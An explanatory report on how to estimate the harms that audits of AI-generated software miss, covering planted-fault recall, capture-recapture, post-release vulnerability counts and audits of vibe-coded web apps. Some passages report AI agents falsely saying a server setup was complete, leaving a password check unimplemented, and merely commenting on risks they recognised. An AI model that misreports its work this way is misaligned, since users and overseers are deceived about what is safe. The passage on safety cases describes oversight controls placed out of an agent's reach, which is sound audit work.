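Suppose an audit finds 18 of 20 planted faults and 27 natural ones. Its estimated recall is 90%, so there should be about 30 natural faults, three of them still hidden. With only 20 planted faults, the true recall could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so the number of hidden faults could range from almost none to about a dozen.

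The estimate also depends on planted and natural faults being equally hard to find. Mahmud tested this on 42 chip designs. Each had one version with a small planted change, such as a swapped operator, and another with a real mistake made by an AI model. The 12 reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted faults and 28 of 504 real ones, about three times as many. Mahmud suggests that a planted change is often a single visible oddity, while a model's own mistake is in code that looks right. If the miss rate in the example above were 30% instead of 10%, there would be about 12 hidden faults instead of three.

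*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The best AI reviewer's F1 score was 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real pull requests. But the median real change was 117 lines long, compared with 5 for the planted ones. The real changes were also labeled automatically, using the lines that a later fix had altered, which can include lines that were only reformatted. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the drop occurred because the bugs were real rather than planted.

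Planting too many faults at once can make an audit look worse than it is. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files that contained one each, but only 39% when each file contained nine. It is safer to plant one fault in each of several copies of the artifact, using mistakes that the same generator made in earlier projects. The auditor should count a fault as found only if the reviewer correctly explains what is wrong. In Mahmud's main test, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty items buggy but gave the real reason for only 41%.

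### Counting the overlap

*Capture-recapture* needs no planted faults. Biologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch on one day and seeing how many of the next day's catch carry a mark. According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers brought it to software inspection in 1992. Two checkers take the place of the two days. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* flaws found by both, the estimated total is:

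$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For CodeQL and Semgrep, this gives 143 × 227 / 126, or about 258 vulnerable samples, which is only about 14 more than the 244 the tools found between them. The manual review found about 421, so both tools had missed about 177.

The formula fails because the tools miss many of the same samples. CodeQL found 126 of the 227 samples that Semgrep found, or 56%, and the formula assumes that it also found 56% of the samples that Semgrep missed. It found only 17 of those 194, or 9%.

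Someone also has to confirm the flagged samples before using the formula. CodeQL flagged 213 samples and Semgrep flagged 437, with 166 in common. Applied to these unconfirmed flags, the formula would give an estimate of 561, which is too high because the tools' false alarms overlap less than their real finds.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested more elaborate versions on inspections of documents with known faults. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends the *jackknife* estimator, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed also recommend it. For two checkers, its simplest form takes the total number of flaws found and adds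 half the number that only one checker found. Here that gives 244 + 118/2 = 303, which is better than 258 but still far below 421.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of faults, and they proposed a correction based on experience. A team can use such a correction only if it knows how many faults its earlier audits missed.

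AI reviewers will probably produce low estimates too, because their errors correlate. Two runs of the same model are especially unsuitable. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the known flaws that models found appeared in all five of their runs. With that much overlap, the estimate would barely exceed the number of flaws the model had already found, even if it always missed many others.

Checks with different coverage cause the opposite error. If one finds only injection flaws and the other only permission faults, their findings don't overlap and the formula divides by zero. Little overlap is therefore weak evidence that many flaws remain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI systems for finding vulnerabilities, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, undisclosed flaws each year. This low rate could mean that there are many flaws or that people search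 in different places.

### When a test finds no harm

A test may also end without any harm, which leaves no finds to compare. Setting the chance of *N* clean sessions, (1 − *p*)^*N*, to 5% gives the highest rate of harm, *p*, that such a test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If *N* sessions are checked and none is harmful, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper limit of 3/*N* on the rate of harmful sessions. After 300 clean sessions, a shop with 100,000 sessions a month could still have 1,000 harmful ones a month. Lowering that limit to ten a month would take 30,000 clean sessions.

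Trials count towards *N* only if they are independent. Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 samples are ten answers to each of 108 tasks. If the ten answers to each task were always all safe or all vulnerable, a clean result would put the limit at 3/108, or 2.8%, rather than 3/1,080, or 0.28%. The test must also be able to detect the harm. If it detects only half of the harmful sessions, the limit doubles to 6/*N*, and if it detects none, a clean result sets no limit.

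When testers feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, they can learn from harmless behaviour too. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) borrows the Good-Turing estimator from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they haven't seen. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If 10,000 inputs produced 12 such behaviours, that chance is about 0.12%. A first error would itself be a new behaviour, so the estimated chance that the next input causes one is at most about 0.12%, provided that input is generated in the same way.

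### Evidence that the generator helped produce

A second check adds less if the generator influenced it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for tasks where AI-written code had been faulty. Tests written independently of the code caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught 14%, because they often encoded the mistake as correct behaviour.

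Independent tests can still be poor at finding faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that AI-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had inputs that trigger the fault and a description of the intended behaviour.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for such evidence in a draft safety case. In it, a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Anything the agent writes while coding, including tests, comments and descriptions of changes, has no weight as evidence unless someone re-establishes it independently. Checking tools that the agent helped build don't count towards the required variety of tools, because they may share its blind spots. The checks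 run where the agent can't alter them, and human reviewers first read a change without the agent's explanation.

One way to check a test is to break the code on purpose. Suppose the agent that built an online shop also wrote a test that customers can't open each other's orders. If the test still passes after someone removes the permission check, it provides no evidence that customers' orders are protected.

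The specification needs the same scrutiny. RobotCorp would block any code that doesn't match an approved requirement, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may be wrong, as when a shop owner asks for a ticked insurance box.

The draft lists measurements that could show whether these controls work, such as the share of planted hostile changes they stop and how often the tools miss the same things. For the code checks, this evidence is still "to be gathered", so the case provides a way to sort evidence but does not prove that the controls work.

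### An audit plan for a web shop

Suppose an AI agent has built an online shop with customer accounts and a paid membership. The table matches possible harms to the checks most likely to catch them:

| Harm | Check most likely to catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The search page leaks customer records | Static analysis, then an injection attack | Data paths the scanner can't follow and the attack doesn't try |
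| A customer opens someone else's order | Harm test with two accounts on every page that shows orders | Pages missing from the list |
| Two customers buy the last item | Load test with simultaneous orders | Timing that never occurs in the test |
| The shop stalls as its catalogue grows | Static rule for unlimited database queries, then a load test | Growth beyond the test |
| Insurance is ticked in advance, or "Only 2 left" is fixed text | Search of the page's code | Pressure through wording or colour |
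| A member tries to cancel but keeps paying | Simulated users, a check for further payments, then hurried human testers | Confusion among people unlike the testers |
| A product page omits an allergy warning | Checklist and the supplier's data | Warnings missing from both |
| A shared family account reveals a private purchase | **None**, unless someone thinks to write a rule | Everything |
| A customer regrets months of small purchases | **None** | Everything |
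| A later programmer reuses a function in an unsafe way | **None** before release | Everything |

The team starts by scanning the code and searching it for ticked boxes and fixed stock messages. An AI reviewer from a different model family then lists every page that shows customer data and the permission each one checks, and a person compares the list with the owner's rules. AI reviewers are a poor choice for the stalling problem, because four of the five models in Kumar and colleagues' test found no performance bugs.

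A single flag on customer data or payments blocks the release until someone resolves it. A complaint about a button's colour goes to a designer without stopping the release. Attacks, load tests and human sessions come last because they cost the most.

After a repair, the team repeats the attack, which should now fail. It then restores the old code to confirm that the attack works again. Wu and colleagues use both tests because a broken test environment would also make the attack fail.

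The team should estimate the missed harms separately for each row, since a good result for injection is weak evidence about permissions. For permissions, it can remove one check at a time from copies of the shop and count how often the harm test detects the missing check. For cancellations, 3,000 independent sessions without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a thousand, but only for members who behave like the test users.

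None of these estimates covers the last three rows, so the audit report should list those risks as unchecked. The team can reduce the last risk by rerunning the permission tests after every change, but it can't test future changes in advance.

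## What deployed artifacts reveal about missed harms

When a harm that was already in an artifact surfaces after release, it is a confirmed false negative of the audit. Suppose an audit of the web shop caught 40 harms and customers run into 10 more over the next six months. The audit's recall was then at most 40 of 50, or 80%. If only a share *f* of the escaped harms has come to light, the recall was lower:

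$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{caught before release}}{\text{caught before release} + \text{surfaced later}/f}$$

If *f* is one in five, the audit missed 50 harms and its recall was 44%. Real use is the last source of ground truth, but nobody knows *f*, and it varies greatly with the type of harm.

### Who notices what

| Source | What it reveals best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release to a few users first | Crashes and sudden changes in behaviour | Slow harms, and attackers who wait for the full release |
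| Monitoring of logs | Failures that leave a trace | Events nobody chose to log, and harm outside the product |
| Complaints | Harm that users notice and blame on the artifact | Manipulation and silent leaks |
| Bug reports and security advisories | Faults that others can reproduce | Private software, and flaws only attackers know |
| Incident databases | Serious harm that reaches the news | Small harms to many people |

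A staged release limits the damage a fault can do, but it also makes rare faults harder to detect because fewer sessions use the new version. If an online shop has 100,000 sessions a month and gives 1% of them the new version, a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first month. If 10% of sessions get the new version, the chance is 63%.

Someone also has to notice the harm. Two passengers assigned the same seat will complain, but the members who left the cancellation page too early think they have cancelled, so most won't complain until they read a bank statement. The shop could find them by searching its logs for people who opened that page, didn't finish and never used the membership again, but it would only do this if it already suspected the page. A customer who rushed to buy because of a false "Only 2 left" message may never find out that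 it was false.

Incident databases depend on what others report. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) says that the OECD's monitor lists over 17,000 AI incidents from news outlets, and that the AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources. A wrong dose given to one patient probably won't make the news, though invented references in a consultancy report can.

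Vadlamani and colleagues point out that no single party can see everything. A company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests never produced.

### Counting published vulnerabilities

The best-known attempt to count the flaws of AI-written code after release is the Vibe Security Radar, which a lab at Georgia Tech started in May 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* describes how it works:

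1. The team collects security advisories from public databases, such as the CVE list of known vulnerabilities in particular products.
2. It finds the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed each vulnerability.
3. It traces the code's history back to the commit that introduced the flaw.
4. It checks that commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
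5. AI agents examine the project's history to judge whether AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar attributed about 18 vulnerabilities to AI tools in 2025, 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, for a total of 74, according to the university's *Bad Vibes*. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that this total runs only to March 20. The tracker's own page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 up to March 24, 43 of them critical or high in severity. These figures are more than eight months old, a long time in this field.

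The real number is higher, because the method misses cases. The tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% came with a fix, leaving about 11,000 to trace. Tracing can also identify the wrong commit. The usual technique looks up who last changed the repaired lines, and *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that this can wrongly identify a commit that only reformatted the code as the origin of the flaw. An agent that tidied an old file may then be blamed for a person's mistake.

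Differences in how often tools sign their commits distort the tracker's count most. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears more often than any other tool, but Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracking project, told Infosecurity Magazine that this is mostly because it always signs its work. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. If two tools each introduced 100 vulnerabilities, but one signed 95% of its commits and the other signed 5%, the tracker would find up to 95 for the first and 5 for the second.

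Claude also leads in a count of repairs. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found public evidence that AI helped fix the vulnerabilities behind 448 advisories, and Claude appeared in 68.3% of them. The paper warns against reading its counts as market share, since tools differ in how consistently they sign their work. Neither count shows that Claude Code is more or less dangerous than its rivals.

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. Zhao bases this partly on OpenClaw, an AI agent apparently built largely by vibe coding. OpenClaw has over 300 advisories, but its developers removed most of the AI signatures, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI wrote the flawed code in all 300, OpenClaw alone would account for about 280 of the roughly 330 to 630 missing cases. The estimate therefore depends heavily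 on how typical OpenClaw is.

Zhao told The Register that the count of 74 is a lower bound, because the rest of the 43,849 advisories scanned at the time include AI-written code that nobody could identify. Dividing the two numbers, which gives 0.17%, therefore doesn't give the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI. The count also doesn't show whether AI code is worse than human code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that signed AI commits precede later human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The paper's preferred explanation is that developers give these agents mostly bug fixes and maintenance, so the result doesn't establish that AI code has fewer bugs.

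Trends are hard to interpret too, because people are searching much harder for vulnerabilities. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 severe vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. A higher count from the tracker might only mean that AI tools are finding more old flaws. Georgia Tech reports that the tracker's team plans to recognise AI-written code by its style. That would extend the tracker to unsigned code but make new counts hard to compare with old ones.

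### Auditing applications that are already live

Researchers can also take a random sample of live applications and look for flaws themselves. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, began with 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and the researchers audited 200 of them.

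Four AI auditors, each pairing one of two coding agents with one of two sets of security instructions, examined each application. The researchers merged duplicates among the auditors' 11,150 reports, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the researchers then checked the 1,287 candidates that remained and confirmed 1,186.

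The researchers found at least one flaw in 91% of the 200 applications and rated about two-thirds of the flaws critical or high in severity. Faulty access control affected 64% of the applications. Together, the applications contained about 15 times as many confirmed flaws as the tracker had attributed to AI across all the advisories it scanned. Most small websites never get an advisory, so advisories alone are a very incomplete record of such flaws.

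The 91% applies to applications that Deng and colleagues found through traces left by Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds websites from a description. They excluded projects with much human-written code. Applications that a professional team reviewed before release may do better.

The paper also tries to estimate what its audit missed. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 applications without seeing the results and found nothing new. Using the rule of three (3/20), the paper derives a miss rate below 15%. Because the sample consists of applications, this limit applies to the share of applications where such reviewers would find something new, not to the share of flaws missed. Many flaws could remain if people and AI auditors overlook the same ones.

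More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user would not have thought to mention, such as checking permissions on the server. Others came from forgotten work. One live site let people log in without checking their password because the agent had left a comment to add the check later and never added it. A functional test with the right password would miss this flaw, but trying a wrong password would have exposed it in seconds.

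### Two open databases

The vulnerability CVE-2025-48757 affected sites built with Lovable. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the sites' databases had inadequate *row-level security*, the rules that determine which records each visitor may read or change. Anyone on the internet could read or alter the tables without logging in. Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, but visitors' data was exposed regardless of who was to blame.

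A site's pages can show each visitor only their own records even when anyone can read its database tables, so a functional test passes. A harm test that requests the tables directly, without logging in, would catch the flaw. A static rule could flag any table without row-level security, but it might miss a table whose security rules let everyone in.

The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said he had not written a single line of its code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, exposing 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. A stranger could impersonate any agent on the site and change any public post. The live database was misconfigured, so an audit that tested the code in a container could have missed the problem. To find it, the auditor would have had to run the same harm test on the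 live system, using test accounts.

Applications continued to expose personal data after the problem was publicized. In September, CHIP Online's *AI ile hazırlanan uygulamalar binlerce kişinin verisini açıkta bırakıyor* (2026) reported that about 16,000 databases on Supabase, a hosting service, were exposing personal data such as addresses and passwords. In November, Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026) described an analysis of 159,041 Lovable applications, of which about 4,000 (2.5%) were leaking private data, including passport scans. That share is far below the 64% of Deng and colleagues' sample that had faulty access control, but leaks are only one result of such faults, and Deng and colleagues read source code as well as probing sites.

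### Harms that users have to define

An auditor can write a test for an open database because everyone agrees that strangers shouldn't read it. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that some other harms can't be specified outside real interaction. The August 2026 position paper concerns AI systems that adapt to each user, such as a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Cha criticises three assumptions behind many audits: that auditors can specify harm without real use, that members of a group experience harm the same way, and that what counts as harm stays the same. As an example of how the last can change, someone may enjoy a chatbot's food suggestions from their own culture and later find them stereotyped.

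Much of the argument assumes that the system changes with its user's history, which a finished program or leaflet doesn't do. Cha accepts that auditors can probe systems whose behaviour is stable and whose outputs they can list. A program can have too many possible inputs to list, but an auditor can at least repeat a test and get the same result. The argument applies in full if the artifact contains a personalised model, such as a generated shop's chatbot that remembers customers.

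Cha's points about people apply better here. A shared family account displays purchases the same way for every household, but whether that hurts anyone depends on who shares the account and what they want to keep private. Interviews before release might uncover the problem, though no general rule could identify the sensitive purchases in each family. People's views of a fixed design can also change, as when a customer looks back on months of small purchases.

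Cha proposes letting users flag harm during use and describe it in their own terms. But the paper deliberately covers only harms that users can identify themselves, so its proposal wouldn't help members who wrongly believe they have cancelled. Cha also discusses at length the burden on people least like the system's typical user, who have the most to report and may have to reveal private details to explain what went wrong.

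### Searching social media for new harms

Many people describe harm online without filing a complaint. In October 2026, Rowe and colleagues published a study of 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model selected 575,000 posts about AI harms and summarised them. It then grouped their topics into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list.

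Some of these harms, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion, were missing from the expert list used for comparison. Posts about this grief surged within days of OpenAI replacing a popular model, much faster than experts could revise a list.

The paper reports a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97 for the selection step, based on a check of 50 selected posts and 50 rejected ones. These figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was about an AI harm. But the model rejected about nine posts for every one it selected, so the same error rate across all rejected posts would mean roughly 100,000 missed posts and a recall of about 80%. Because this estimate is based on a single missed post, the true recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 99%.

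There is a bigger gap for AI-made artifacts, because the model was told to exclude posts that don't explicitly mention an AI tool, and a customer stuck on a cancellation page rarely knows that AI designed it. Posts describing faulty artifacts come mainly from the people who asked AI to make them. One user wrote that their agent kept saying a system was fully set up, when the part that runs on the server "was NEVER actually set up".

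Rowe and colleagues say that their method also works on support tickets and app reviews. A shop could apply it to its own tickets and drop the requirement that they mention AI, but it would still hear only from people who know that something went wrong. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers present their results as a way to decide what to study more closely, not as a measure of how common each harm is.

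### From an incident to a check

When a harm surfaces, the team should first establish whether the audit missed it through low recall or missing coverage, and then add what would have caught it:

| What happened | What to add |
|---|---|
| Strangers could read the database | A rule that flags unprotected tables, and a test that requests every table without logging in |
| The site accepted any password | A test with a wrong password, and a search for comments about unfinished work |
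| Members only thought they had cancelled | A simulated user who sees only headings and prominent buttons, and an alert for payments after an abandoned cancellation |
| A leaflet omitted the dose for kidney disease | A required item on the checklist for every leaflet |

A new persona should be based on what the affected people did, as shown by logs or interviews. Rowe and colleagues also suggest directing attack tests at the types of harm growing fastest in public discussion.

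The team should then search its other projects for the same flaw. Zhao points out that millions of developers use the same models, so the same bugs appear in different projects. An attacker who finds one can search for it elsewhere.

Auditors can also use past failures to test the generator. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and had an agent build the same feature again. They ran each case three times in each of eight set-ups. Using GPT-5.6 Terra and a short request, the agent recreated the flaw in 25.7% of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced this rate to 11.0%, and a set of reusable security instructions reduced it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its own changes reduced it only to 23.8%. A detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the request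 too literally.

The security instructions cut the flaw rate for unstated security rules from 24.2% to 9.1%, but the rate for forgotten work stayed at 28.6%. Across all set-ups, the agent had recognised the risk in 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, but it often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend that an unresolved risk block the agent from finishing.

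Once auditors add a rule or test for a harm, they can no longer use that harm to estimate the audit's recall, because the audit now checks for it specifically. The next estimate has to use harms that surface after that.
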